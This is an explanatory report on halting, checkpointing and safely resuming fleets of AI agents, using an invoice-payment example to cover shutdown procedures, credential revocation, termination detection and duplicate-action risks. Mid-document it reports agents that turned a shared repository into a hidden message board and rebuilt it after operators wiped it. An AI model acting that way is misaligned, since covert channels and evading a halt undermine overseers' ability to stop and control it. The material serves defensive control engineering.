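This method fails when messages can travel in a loop. If the payer can send questions back to the checker, each waits for a barrier from the other, and neither ever saves. Carbone and colleagues solve this by having a task save once barriers have arrived on all its inputs except those that close a loop. The task then logs whatever arrives over the loop until the barrier arrives there too. They find the loops beforehand from the computation's fixed plan. A fleet has no such plan if its agents decide whom to ask as they run, so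 the general marker algorithm probably suits it better.

Waiting for barriers can also take hours when one path is slow, according to Apache Flink's *Stateful Stream Processing*. Flink therefore offers a second kind of checkpoint, in which the barrier overtakes waiting records and the system saves those records too. Flink can also skip the waiting and keep reading every input, but then the saved state includes some records from after the barrier. The task receives those records again after a restore, just as the payer receives the approval again when the checker sends it twice.

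Fragkoulis, van Deursen and colleagues report that virtually all stream processors that promise to count each record exactly once use a variant of Flink's checkpoints, though they describe the reasons for this preference as anecdotal. Naiad, an earlier system, halted the whole computation, took a snapshot and then resumed it. Carbone and colleagues criticise this method for slowing the work, but a planned pause stops the work anyway, so the method is a sensible choice there.

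Some agent frameworks do something similar by working in rounds. LangChain's LangGraph treats a job as a graph whose nodes are functions or agents. In each round, called a super-step, it runs all the nodes that are ready, waits for them to finish and adds their results to a shared state. According to LangChain's documentation, it saves a checkpoint of that state at every super-step. Between rounds no node is running and no result is on its way to another node, so the checkpoint is a consistent cut. The drawback is that every round lasts as long as its slowest node.

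If a node fails during a round, LangChain's software keeps the results of the nodes that finished and doesn't rerun those nodes when it resumes. The failed node does run again, so if it had already paid an invoice, it may pay it a second time.

### Shared files and outside services

Chandy and Lamport assume that processes share no memory, but the invoice agents share a file. Suppose the checker writes its approval in the file instead of sending a message, and the payer reads it there. If the harness saves the checker before the write and the payer after the read, the cut passes the consistency test because no message went between them. Yet the payer's saved state depends on an approval that is missing from the checker's saved state. Markers don't prevent this because they aren't passed through the file.

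One remedy is to treat the file as a member of the fleet, with its contents as its state. Each write is then a message to the file, and each read is a message from it. A small program that handled all access to the file could receive markers and pass them on. This works only if the agents can't bypass the program, and an agent with a command line can usually edit the disk directly. If they can bypass it, it is safer to halt all the agents that share the disk and copy it while they are stopped.

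Many systems already limit how agents share data. *CoAgent* (2026) sorts current practice into three approaches: running one agent at a time, giving each agent its own part of the data to change, and giving each agent a copy to merge at the end. All three also make saving easier. When agents run one at a time, the operator can save everything between turns. When each agent has its own copy, that copy can be saved in the agent's checkpoint, at least until the merge. Giving each agent its own part of the data to change helps less, because an agent may still read what another has written.

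The theory for the remaining cases is new. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (March 2026) states that consistency for memory shared by several agents "has not been formally defined" and that dependencies between agents are usually implicit. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (June 2026) provides a formal model and defines levels of consistency. In its model, an agent reads the shared memory, works out what to write, and then writes. An agent paused between reading and writing resumes with a plan based on what it read earlier, though the memory may have changed since. The model doesn't exactly match any one system in use, so it is hard to tell how far its guarantees would apply in practice.

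A consistent cut can still include an agent saved halfway through an operation. Ravishankar, Kulkarni and Vaidya (2025) point out in *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* that the marker algorithm, applied unchanged to copies of a database on several machines, can save the partial changes of unfinished transactions. They require a snapshot to contain only finished transactions and every transaction that those depended on. Similarly, each agent in a fleet has to save at a safe boundary, and the saved states together have to form a consistent cut.

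The survey treats the outside world, which here includes the bank, as a process that can't go back to an earlier state. So before the system sends anything out, it must ensure that it can restore the state it is sending from. It must also save each input from outside before acting on it, because the sender may be unable to send it again.

With coordinated checkpoints alone, the whole fleet would have to save before each of the 100 payments, whereas pessimistic logging needs only the payer's own log. This is a good reason to use logging for agents that often act on other people's systems. Neither method reverses a payment, so the restored states of all four agents may show invoice 17 as unpaid after the bank has sent the money.

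## How is a whole fleet brought to a halt?

Halt markers stop the agents that receive them. Halting a whole fleet takes a longer procedure, because a fleet also has sub-agents on other machines, background commands, scheduled jobs and requests already on their way to a bank.

### The procedure

The operator, or a supervising program acting for the operator, has eight things to do, usually in this order:

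1. Admit no new work. The coordinator hands out no more invoices, and no harness starts another agent.
2. Pass the halt to every agent, including every sub-agent.
3. Drain the fleet. Each agent continues to its next safe boundary, saves its state and stops.
4. Stop whatever misses the deadline, and record its unfinished actions as unresolved.
5. Hold undelivered messages in a queue that will survive the pause.
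6. Disable schedules, automatic restarts and anything else that could start work later.
7. Revoke the agents' access to outside services.
8. Verify that everything has stopped.

The order of the steps depends partly on the reason for the halt. The operator normally revokes access late, because the payer needs its bank login to check whether a payment went through. If the payer is sending money to the wrong people, the operator revokes its access first. If a job is due to start in two minutes, the operator must disable it before beginning a five-minute drain.

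The first step is to stop new work from starting, because stopping one agent can start another. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which cancelling a subtask lets any subtask waiting for it go ahead, with a cancellation notice in place of the missing result. Cancelling such a fleet one subtask at a time could set off new work with each cancellation.

Admission also has to stay closed until somebody decides to resume. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough et al., 2026) describes how agents turned a shared software repository into a message board during the evaluations that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The operators halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board.

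In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) proposes a similar procedure, called coordinated shutdown, for halting tests of AI agents, but does not report a trial of it. The test environment records everything each agent has started, delegated or scheduled, and the permissions each task uses. To stop a test, a shutdown controller uses these records to cancel running and waiting tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work. The agents must not be able to alter the records or the controller.

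Stopping an agent can trigger new work, because a program may start a task when the agent's regular signal ceases. Lu's controller has to disable that task before it stops the agent. In the invoice job, a monitoring program might start a replacement whenever the payer has sent no signal for a minute. Halting the payer would then create a second payer, which might repeat the first one's unfinished payment. If a service has to keep running during the halt, Lu requires a trusted replacement to take over before the agent stops.

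### Finding every agent

Suppose the checker has started a sub-agent on another machine to read a scanned delivery note for invoice 18. The coordinator has no record of this sub-agent, so a halt that covers only the four agents on the coordinator's list leaves it running.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that interrupting work spread across large future networks of agents requires reliable tracking of every process that an agent has started or delegated. It also calls for a safe way to resume, in case the interruption turns out to have been unnecessary.

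EdgeCitadel, the software that runs the agents in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, shows how such tracking can work. To start another agent, an agent must send a request to a program on its own machine. That program checks the agent's permissions, logs the new task and puts the task in a queue, all in a single database transaction, so neither the task nor its record can exist without the other.

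Even if the records are complete, the supervisor can miss an agent by reading them too early. It might read the list of agents just before the checker starts a sub-agent. The checker might then receive the halt and stop while its sub-agent keeps running. The supervisor can prevent this by closing admission to new agents on every machine before it reads the list.

The operator may also have to cancel tasks one at a time. A2A, a protocol that lets agents on different servers give one another tasks, has no command to cancel everything. According to Zhan and colleagues, the operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel each one, and any cancellation may fail.

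### The slowest agent sets the pace

A fleet finishes draining only when its last agent reaches a safe boundary, so a large fleet takes longer to drain than a small one even if its agents are no slower.

To estimate the wait, suppose that the agents' remaining times are independent and exponentially distributed with mean *m*. This means that an agent needs *m* more on average, however long it has already been working. With *N* agents running, the first to finish takes *m*/*N* on average. The next takes a further *m*/(*N* − 1), and so on until the last agent, which takes a further *m*. The expected wait for all of them is therefore

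*m*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*).

The number of agents still running after a time *T* is *N*e^(−*T*/*m*) on average. With *m* = 30 seconds, the two formulas give:

| Agents | Expected wait for the last one | Agents still running after two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88 seconds | 0.2 |
| 100 | 156 seconds | 2 |
| 1,000 | 225 seconds | 18 |

Each tenfold increase in fleet size adds a little over a minute to the wait. In the fleet of 1,000, the average agent finishes after 30 seconds, then sits idle for more than three minutes, a total of about 54 hours of lost agent time across the fleet. With a two-minute deadline, about 982 agents would stop cleanly, and the operator would have to deal with the other 18.

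The real wait can be much longer, because the lengths of tool calls vary more than an exponential distribution allows. Suppose that agents spend all their time on tool calls, and that 99 in 100 calls take ten seconds while the other takes ten minutes. The average call takes about 16 seconds, so the formula predicts a wait of two minutes for 1,000 agents. But at any moment, about 38% of the agents are in a ten-minute call, because those calls last so much longer. The last of them to finish will need almost the full ten minutes.

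Agents' waits aren't independent either. An overloaded model provider slows all of them at once. If the operator wants to finish every invoice already handed out, the checker, payer and mailer must handle each invoice in sequence, so their times add up.

Some waits have no clear end. In one of Joshi's runs, a command with a three-second time limit held up the agent for 45 seconds. In another, the model provider never replied, and the harness was still waiting after 1,000 seconds, when the test ended. A drain therefore needs a deadline that a separate program enforces.

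### Draining or stopping at once

Draining a fleet, which means letting agents finish their current subtasks before they stop, saves work. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* includes rules that favor letting a subtask finish unless there is strong evidence that it is beyond saving, because cancelling it wastes the agent's time and the setup of its virtual machine, and a half-finished subtask contributes nothing to the answer.

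A bigger advantage of draining is that it leaves fewer actions with unknown outcomes. If 20 of 1,000 agents are waiting for a bank to confirm payments when the operator kills their harnesses, somebody has to check whether those 20 payments went through before the fleet can safely resume. Draining for one minute first might resolve all 20.

But agents can do more harm while they drain. Zhan and colleagues simulated a smart-home fault in which a planning agent gave an assistant a schedule that named the wrong device. By the time a late alert went off, the assistant had sent seven wrong commands to a lamp, and 13 more were still to come, the first 7.6 seconds later (medians over several runs). A 30-second drain that let the assistant keep sending commands would probably have let some of those 13 through.

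In a set of test workflows, the agents had issued only one of 76 preventable actions when the alert went off, so most of the harm that a halt could still prevent was in work that hadn't run yet. Closing admission should prevent many such actions even if the agents then take a while to drain.

The operator can also block external actions immediately and let everything else finish. In EdgeCitadel, actions on registered outside devices pass through a gateway, which checks permission again at the last moment. The check uses the same lock as an incoming stop command, so the gateway either accepts an action before the stop command or refuses it. The agents can still finish their calculations, save their state and record answers that arrive. The stop command takes time to travel, though, and commands to the busiest of three sites sometimes took 2.3 seconds.

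A full halt also stops agents that have nothing to do with the problem. Tomašev and colleagues propose graded measures, from slowing particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity. Airlock, a system that Zhan and colleagues built on top of EdgeCitadel, records what each agent has read and stops only the work that a faulty output has reached.

In the smart home, rejecting the faulty schedule after the assistant had read it didn't prevent any of the 13 wrong commands. Blocking all device commands prevented them, but it also blocked ten correct commands from a separate agent that had never read the schedule. Airlock blocked the 13 wrong commands and allowed the ten correct ones.

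The system's own developers ran these tests and supplied alerts that named the faulty output. The method also depends on up-to-date records. When they ran 63 agents on two machines, the records reached the central controller tens of seconds late, and in 21 of 22 runs the agents took at least one more wrong action after the alert. An operator who isn't sure the records are complete and current should halt the whole fleet.

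### What a stop has to do inside each harness

None of this works unless each harness stops properly when it receives the halt. Joshi's paper sets out requirements for a stop, ways they can fail and a test for them. After accepting a stop, a harness should

- start no tool and send no request to the model,
- withdraw every open request for a person's approval,
- stop the agent's sub-agents and have them report who stopped them,
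- later tell the model only what is true about the interruption, and
- run its closing routines and exit with the correct code.

A harness that checks for a stop order once per step can still start a tool after the order arrives. Joshi describes the safer option of checking before every tool call and every model request. The order should also go ahead of other waiting messages, or the harness may process those first.

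A misleading message from the harness can make an agent skip work after the fleet resumes. In one failure Joshi lists, the stop closes an approval request, and the harness reports this to the model as "denied, do not retry". The payer might never pay invoice 17 if it received that message, although nobody had refused the payment.

The test uses a scripted stand-in for the model provider that can hold a request open. The tester stops the harness at six different moments:

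- before it sends a request
- while a reply is arriving
- while a person has an approval request to answer
- while one of the builder's own scripts is running slowly
- in the middle of a tool call
- while the harness is waiting to retry a failed request

The tester repeats the stop during an approval request and the stop during a slow script thirty times each, because failures in these two cases depend on exact timing. Each time, the test checks that no new tool or request has started, that no process started by the harness is still running, and that the message to the model, the exit code and the closing routines are correct. The test orders events by sequence number instead of clock time, since two events can occur in the same millisecond.

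Joshi's own harness failed the requirements about telling the model the truth and exiting correctly when it let the 30-second command run to the end after an interrupt, although it sent no further requests to the model. In the one run that tested it, a stop while the model was writing took effect at once. In 15 of 88 runs of various kinds, a process started by a tool was still alive one second after the harness had exited. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) calls work that outlives its cancellation a "cancellation orphan" and equates it with a forty-year-old problem in calls between computers.

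### Idle agents and messages in flight

Even if every harness stops its tools correctly, the supervisor still needs a way to detect when the fleet has finished draining, and asking each agent whether it is idle isn't enough.

Suppose the operator has closed admission and is letting the fleet finish invoice 17, the only one left. The checker has sent its approval and is idle. The payer hasn't received the approval yet, so it is idle too, as are the coordinator and the mailer. All four correctly report that they are idle. A moment later, the approval arrives and the payer sends $500.

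Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman (2026), in *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm*, give the standard definition, by which a computation has terminated when every participant is passive and no messages are in transit. Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) found a way to detect this when the work starts at one point and spreads as participants pass tasks on. Every message eventually gets a signal in return. Each agent keeps two counts:

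- *C* is the number of messages it has received and not yet answered with a signal.
- *D* is the number of messages it has sent for which it has received no signal.

An agent may send messages only while its *C* is above zero, so it must keep *C* above zero until it has no more messages to send. It may send a signal if *C* > 1, or if *C* = 1 and *D* = 0. It sends its last signal to the agent whose message first brought it into the work. The supervising program that started the job waits until its own *D* is zero.

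For invoice 17, the counts change as follows, with *C* before *D* in each cell:

| Event | Coordinator | Checker | Payer | Mailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker has received the invoice | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Checker sends its approval | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Payer receives the approval | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Payer pays and notifies the mailer | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
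| Mailer sends the letter and signals the payer | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Payer signals the checker | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Checker signals the coordinator | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Coordinator signals the supervisor | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

After the checker sends its approval, all four agents are idle, but the checker can't signal the coordinator because its *D* is 1. The coordinator therefore can't signal the supervisor, which correctly keeps waiting.

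The method works because every agent with work outstanding is linked to the agent whose message started it working. These links form a tree with the supervisor at its root, and no agent can leave the tree while it has others below it. When the supervisor has no unanswered messages, the tree is empty and no agent can send another message. Dijkstra and Scholten also prove the converse, that once the work has ended, the last signal reaches the supervisor after a bounded number of steps.

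The basic method adds one signal for every message, and the agents have to keep the counts from the start of the job. If an agent crashes, it never sends its signal and the supervisor waits forever. Fokkink and colleagues solve this problem for a different method, in which a token travels round all the participants and adds up messages sent minus messages received. Their version keeps a separate count for each participant, so it can discard the counts of those that crashed. But it needs a failure detector that never reports a live participant as crashed. Such a detector requires known limits on network delays and processing times, which are hard to set for an agent that may spend ten minutes on one command.

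If messages are held during a halt instead of delivered, they can't wake a halted agent, so a simple count is enough to check for missing messages. Once all four agents have stopped, the supervisor subtracts the number of messages received from the number sent. The saved queues should hold the difference. If they hold fewer, the missing messages are still in transit or have been lost.

The supervisor shouldn't rely on a single count of sent and received messages taken while agents are still running. It might count one message's receipt but miss its sending, and that error could hide another message still in transit by making the totals match. Safra's algorithm, which Fokkink and colleagues extend, collects the counts with a token that passes from agent to agent. It marks agents that have received messages since the token's last visit, and if the token reaches a marked agent, it goes round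 again.

### Checking that nothing can still act

Termination detection covers only the agents and messages that take part in it. Suppose an agent has scheduled a bank payment for Friday. The operator cancels the agent's task, its process exits, and the bank revokes the agent's login. The bank still makes the payment on Friday, because once scheduled, it no longer depends on the login.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual evidence that an agent has stopped is too weak. Accepting a cancellation request doesn't show that the work has ended. A process can exit and leave tasks in a queue elsewhere, and revoking one credential may not revoke others that the agent derived from it.

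One proposal for halting a fleet is to withdraw its authorisation at the source, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it, and to have each outside service refuse any further action that relies on it. Each service then has to account for the actions it accepted before it began refusing.

Their tests used a separate process that tried to carry out an action scheduled before the stop. With cancellation alone, the action went through in both runs, even though the process had acknowledged the cancellation. Withdrawing the authorisation only at its source also failed to prevent the action in the one run that tested it. When the service also refused the old authorisation, the action failed in both runs. It also failed in one run after a restart and in another where the process had outdated information. The actions only wrote harmless records, and no real outside service took part, so the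 tests show how the mechanism works but not whether a bank would support it.

A planned pause may not require permanently revoking the agents' permissions or credentials. Zhan and colleagues distinguish such revocation from reversible holds, which can apply to a task, its outputs or a single message. Holds are more convenient if the same agents will resume later. Revocation is safer if someone distrusts the agents or thinks their credentials have leaked, but the operator must then issue new credentials before resuming.

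Lu assigns the final check to a verifier that is independent of the program that carried out the shutdown. The verifier looks for running processes, waiting tasks and remaining access, and the agents can't change its criteria or evidence. Ordinary software can do much of this, because checking whether a process is still running is far easier than doing the agent's job. In an emergency, the controller stops the agents first and the verifier checks afterwards. People then use the findings, which cover only the conditions the verifier examined, to decide whether the work can safely resume.

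Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts: "quiescent", "not quiescent" and "indeterminate". If a service doesn't answer, the verdict stays indeterminate no matter how long the verifier waits.

For the invoice fleet, the verifier would look for surviving processes on every machine, compare the message counts with the saved queues, read the list of scheduled jobs, and try the payer's bank login to confirm it no longer works. It would also ask the bank for all pending and scheduled payments. If the bank cannot list them, the verdict is indeterminate even if every other check succeeds, and somebody should watch the account during the pause.

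## What has to be saved, and how often?

A halted fleet can resume only from what its harnesses saved. A planned halt leaves time to save everything, but after a crash the fleet has only its last checkpoint, which may be old or incomplete.

### Six layers of state

In the invoice job, the state worth saving has six layers:

| Layer | Example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and plan | The checker's reasons for approving invoice 17, and its list of invoices still to check | The agent starts over, or carries on without knowing what is left |
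| Undelivered messages | The approval on its way to the payer | Nobody pays invoice 17, though the checker has finished with it |
| Workspace files | The shared status file | The agents remember files that are missing or have different contents |
| Running processes | A browser logged in to the bank | Later commands that rely on the process fail |
| Outstanding approvals | A manager's pending decision on a large invoice | The manager's answer reaches no one, or the agent asks again |
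| Effect log | The payment requests sent, with the bank's answers | The payer can't tell which payments went out without asking the bank |

Spending and time limits are easy to overlook. *Agent Checkpointing*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how Inspect, the institute's program for testing AI models, saves long test runs. Each checkpoint includes the tokens (units of text a model reads and writes), money and time the run has used. Runs resumed from checkpoints made by older versions of Inspect start with those totals at zero, so they get their whole allowance again.

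Some things are better left out of a checkpoint. UK AISI warns that one of Inspect's two ways of saving files stores them unencrypted, so any password in those files is readable in the checkpoint. Network connections can't usefully be saved, so the harness has to open new ones when the agent resumes.

### Three classes of checkpoint

Existing software rarely saves all six layers. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents and sorted them into three classes by the main kind of state they restore.

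- **Framework-state checkpoints** hold what the agent framework itself manages, such as the conversation, intermediate results and progress through the job. LangGraph and CrewAI work this way.
- **Workspace-state checkpoints** add the files the agent works on. Cline, a coding agent, and Hermes, a general-purpose one, keep copies of these files in a separate repository of git, the standard program for tracking versions of files.
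- **OS- or VM-state checkpoints** capture the agent's whole computing environment, including the memory of running programs. E2B, which rents out isolated environments called sandboxes, offers these.

Systems in the same class can restore different things. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. Hermes restores the files but undoes only the most recent turn of the conversation. It also skips files larger than 10 megabytes and by default keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project.

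Wu, Li and colleagues describe all of this with one model. An agent system has components *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, which might be two agents, a conversation store and a file system. A checkpoint covers some subset *K* of them. Restoring it returns the components in *K* to their saved states. The others may keep their current state, restart or be rebuilt from another source, and the outside world does not change. The agent therefore resumes with states from different times. The payer's conversation might date from 2:00, the shared file from 2:10 and the bank's records from 2:15. The bank's records would still date from 2:15 even if *K* included every component.

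The model builds on Chandy and Lamport's work but doesn't represent messages in transit separately. If a framework saves pending messages, they are part of a component's state in the model. This works for software that runs all its agents in one process, but a fleet of separate processes also needs to save its queues.

### Saving the conversation

Framework checkpoints are usually small. In LlamaIndex's framework, developers build a job from functions that pass each other events. LlamaIndex's *Writing durable workflows* explains that a job's state consists of the events still in progress and a store of shared data. The framework saves nothing by default, so the developer has to convert both to text and save it, for example each time a function finishes. If the framework can't convert even one value to text, the whole checkpoint fails.

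How well does an agent recover if it gets back only its conversation? Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, tested this by recording agents on tasks that they could solve. They replayed the recordings with one crash at a random point in each and counted how many still ended correctly:

| What the system restored | Claude Code, terminal tasks | iFlow CLI, terminal tasks | SWE-agent, code repairs |
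|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Conversation, files and processes (Crab) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Restoring files was enough for the code repairs, which needed only the right files at the end, but the terminal tasks often depended on programs running in the background.

A replayed agent can't notice that something is missing and repair it, so Wu, Chang and colleagues also ran 50 terminal tasks with a live model. When only the conversation was restored, the success rate rose from 6% in replay to 28% with the live model. When both the conversation and files were restored, the rate fell from 48% to 34%, because some agents noticed missing state and made changes that disrupted the run further. Telling a resumed agent to check its surroundings may therefore help, but it is a poor substitute for restoring them.

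### Saving the files

*AgentRewind* takes a snapshot of the workspace after every model call and every tool call. It stores the snapshots in a git repository outside the workspace to keep them separate from any repository the agent is using. Each entry in the run's log records the snapshots from before and after the call. To restore a checkpoint, the system compares the current files with the chosen snapshot, deletes files created since, and brings back the old versions of the rest.

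On 82 engineering tasks, letting the agent rewind to undo its own mistakes raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. When the system rewound the conversation but not the files, the rate was 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding. These tests were about correcting mistakes rather than recovering from crashes, but they show how much harm a mismatch between an agent's memory and its files can do.

The snapshots also leave out running programs, empty folders and most file permissions. If the workspace is itself a git repository, restoring a snapshot reverts the files but not the git history. *AgentRewind* gives no figures for how long the snapshots take or how much storage they use.

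### Saving the running programs

A snapshot of the whole environment restores files and running programs, but saving the programs requires copying their memory. In tests by Wu, Chang and colleagues, a file snapshot took at most about 22 milliseconds, because the file system copied only what later changed. Saving the memory of 64 environments at once, at one gigabyte each, took 47 seconds. This delay is a problem for a planned halt, when a whole fleet may try to save at once.

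The same overhead slows agents down when everything is saved after every step. The slowdown was too small to notice with 16 agents on one machine, but with 96, the median terminal task took 476 seconds instead of 126, which was slower than starting over after the crash.

Crab avoids most of these saves. It sits between the agent and the model, and treats each new request to the model as a sign that the previous step's tools have finished. It then checks whether the step left any lasting change:

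1. If nothing changed, it saves nothing.
2. If only files changed, it takes a file snapshot.
3. If programs started, stopped or changed their memory, it saves those too.

Temporary programs that have already ended don't count as changes to save. Between 70% and 87% of steps left nothing to save. On 2,063 steps that the developers labelled by hand, Crab missed no change it should have saved.

Crab also saves while the model is writing its next reply. If the reply arrives before the save is complete, Crab holds it back until the save finishes, so the agent can't act from a state that a crash would erase. With one crash per task, the runs took at most 1.9% longer than runs with no crashes and no checkpoints. *DeltaBox* (2026) also restores files and programs together, and reduces the overhead by switching between layers of the file system while the sandbox is running.

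Crab's perfect score applies to tasks that stayed inside the sandbox. When the agent runs outside the sandbox and a crash interrupts a command, Crab restores the last checkpoint and runs the command again. That works for compiling a program, because the restored environment contains no trace of the first attempt. But if the command was a payment, the bank may already have carried it out, so running it again could make the payment twice.

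### Saving a way to undo remote changes

A checkpoint normally can't contain another company's database. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends checkpoints to some outside services by saving a position in a list of requests instead. All requests to the service pass through an intermediary program. Before a request changes a database row, the program saves the row's old contents, and afterwards it records which rows the request touched. It uses this information to build a compensating action that reverses the change.

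To take a checkpoint, Planarian blocks new calls and waits for running ones to finish. It then freezes the sandbox, saves its files and programs, and records the current position in the list of requests. To return to a checkpoint, it runs the compensating actions for all later requests in reverse order and restores the sandbox. If it restores the payer's files to 2:00, it also undoes the database changes made since then.

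In a replay of 50 database tasks, saving a checkpoint after every request added only 3% to the total time. The requests took 1.3 times as long, but they were a small part of that time.

The prototype covers only database commands sent through one kind of server, and it rejects any command it can't reverse. It couldn't make a bank transfer reversible. Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else changes the data the agent works with. In a shared database, restoring an old row could erase someone else's later correction. The program also logs the compensating action only after the database has made the change, so a crash between the two steps could leave a change missing from the log.

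### Checkpoints and durable execution

A checkpoint records an agent's state at one moment, and a crash loses everything after that moment. Durable execution, like message logging, records the result of each model or tool call as soon as the call completes. After a crash, the software reruns the agent's program from the beginning. It returns the recorded results instead of repeating the calls, until the program reaches the first call with no recorded result.

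Suppose ten researcher agents run side by side in one process, and each needs 20 calls to answer its question. Five have finished and four are on their 11th call when the last agent, on its 15th call, runs out of memory and crashes the process. By then the agents have completed 5 × 20 + 4 × 10 + 14 = 154 calls.

| What the system saves | Completed calls it must repeat |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint before the ten start, and one after all have finished | 154 |
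| The result of each finished researcher | 54 |
| The result of each completed call | 0 |

The five interrupted calls have no recorded result, so all three methods run them again unless something first checks what happened to them.

According to their documentation, frameworks offer roughly what the second row describes. LangGraph keeps the results from the finished parts of a round. In LlamaIndex's example, a run that processes eight items at a time crashes after finishing 60 of 100. The 60 don't have to be repeated if the last checkpoint includes them, but up to eight others start over. LlamaIndex calls this "at-least-once", meaning that a function may run more than once, and tells developers to make every function safe to repeat. Otherwise, a research agent that buys a $500 market report may buy it twice.

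Restate and Diagrid both sell durable execution and argue that checkpoints aren't enough. Restate's *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* points out that a checkpoint library stops working when the process it runs in crashes. Another program then has to notice the crash, find the right checkpoint and restart the agent, and developers often have to build it themselves. Restate wants software that detects the failure and restarts the work within milliseconds.

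The argument serves Restate's business, but LlamaIndex's own documentation supports much of it. The framework has no built-in checkpointing, and developers who don't want to manage checkpoints can add DBOS, which records each change in a job's progress in a database. The gap between the methods also depends partly on how often a framework saves checkpoints. One that saved a checkpoint after every call would lose no more completed calls than durable execution.

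Durable execution has to be combined with saved files. If the record shows that an agent wrote a report, replay returns "report written" even if the disk that held the report is gone. Files can also be ahead of the agent's memory. Wu, Chang and colleagues describe an agent that writes "a" to a file and then adds "b". If a crash returns the agent's memory to the point between the two steps but leaves the file as it is, the agent adds "b" again and the file reads "abb". Crab prevents this by answering the agent's repeated requests from a record until the agent's memory has caught up with the files.

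### How often to save

If saving takes time, saving too often wastes it, and saving too rarely loses more work in each crash. John Young published a simple approximation for the best interval in 1974. Let *C* be the time one checkpoint takes, *M* the average time between crashes and *T* the interval between checkpoints. Saving uses up a fraction *C*/*T* of the time. A crash loses half an interval of work on average and happens once every *M*, so crashes use up a fraction *T*/(2*M*). The total is

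*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*),

which is smallest when the two terms are equal, at

*T* = √(2*CM*).

With a checkpoint that takes 2 seconds and a crash every 4 hours, or 14,400 seconds, *T* = √(2 × 2 × 14,400) = 240 seconds. Other intervals cost more:

| Interval | Time spent saving | Work lost to crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.3% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| 4 minutes | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 16 minutes | 0.2% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
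| 1 hour | 0.1% | 12.5% | 12.6% |

Saving four times too often or too rarely only about doubles the overhead, so a rough estimate of the crash rate is good enough. The approximation assumes that crashes are random and that the interval between saves is short compared with the time between crashes. It leaves out restart time, which doesn't depend on the interval.

How often a fleet should save depends on how many agents have to return to a checkpoint when one crashes. Suppose each of 100 agents crashes once every 4 hours on average, independently of the others. If every crash sends the whole fleet back to its last shared checkpoint, this happens every 144 seconds on average. The best interval between saves then falls to 24 seconds, and saving and lost work together take up about a sixth of the fleet's time. If only the crashed agent goes back, as with durable execution, each agent can keep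 its 240-second interval and spend only 1.7% of its time on saving and lost work.

For agents, *C* is often much smaller than 2 seconds. If a file snapshot takes 20 milliseconds, saving every 24 seconds is justified. If the harness saves while the agent is already waiting for the model, the agent loses almost no time, so it is reasonable to save after every step that changed something.

The actual interval between checkpoints may be longer than the chosen one, because many harnesses save only between steps. UK AISI's Inspect lets users set the interval in steps, minutes or tokens, with a default of 500,000 tokens. Counting tokens makes sense because redoing lost work uses tokens again. Inspect never interrupts a step to save, so a checkpoint that comes due during a ten-minute command has to wait until the command ends.

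### External effects can't wait for the interval

Young's formula measures lost work by the time an agent needs to redo it. That is wrong for payments, because redoing one can send the money twice. If an agent sends $500 every ten seconds and saves a checkpoint every 240 seconds, it will have made an average of 12 payments since its last checkpoint when it crashes. Redoing them would take two minutes and could cost $6,000 in duplicate payments.

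The harness should therefore write to the effect log at every payment request and every answer from the bank, however often it saves ordinary checkpoints. It should do the same for every answer from a person. If a manager approves a payment and the harness crashes before saving the approval, somebody has to ask the manager again.

The effect log must also be stored where no rollback can change it. If it is an ordinary file in the workspace, restoring an older snapshot deletes its newest entries, which are the ones the payer needs.

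A failed write to the effect log matters more than a failed checkpoint. When a checkpoint fails, Inspect by default logs a warning and lets the test continue, which is sensible when the worst outcome is rerunning a test. But if the payer can't write to the effect log, it shouldn't send the payment.

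## How does a resumed agent avoid repeating an action?

When a fleet resumes, the harness reads the effect log to find out which actions it still has to carry out. This is easy for most entries but difficult for requests that have no recorded answer.

### One payment and six places to crash

Suppose the payer's harness handles the $500 for invoice 17 in a fixed order. It writes the planned payment to the effect log, sends the request to the bank, receives the answer and writes the answer to the log. It can crash at any point along the way:

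| When the harness crashes | Effect log | Bank | What to do on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before logging the plan | No entry | No payment | Start the payment as usual |
| After logging the plan, before sending | "Planned" | No payment | Send the request |
| While the request is on its way | "Planned" | Will pay shortly | Wait, then record the payment |
| After the bank pays, before the answer arrives | "Planned" | Paid | Record the payment |
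| After the answer arrives, before logging it | "Planned" | Paid | Record the payment |
| After logging the answer | "Paid" | Paid | Nothing |

Four of the six crashes leave identical logs, but the harness should send the request after only one of them. After the other three, sending it again would pay the supplier twice.

An extra log entry can't reliably show whether a payment request was sent, because the log and the payment are on different computers and the harness has no way to change both in one step. If the harness writes "sent" just before sending the request, a crash in between can leave an entry for a request that never went out. If it writes "sent" just afterwards, a crash in between can leave a request at the bank with no entry.

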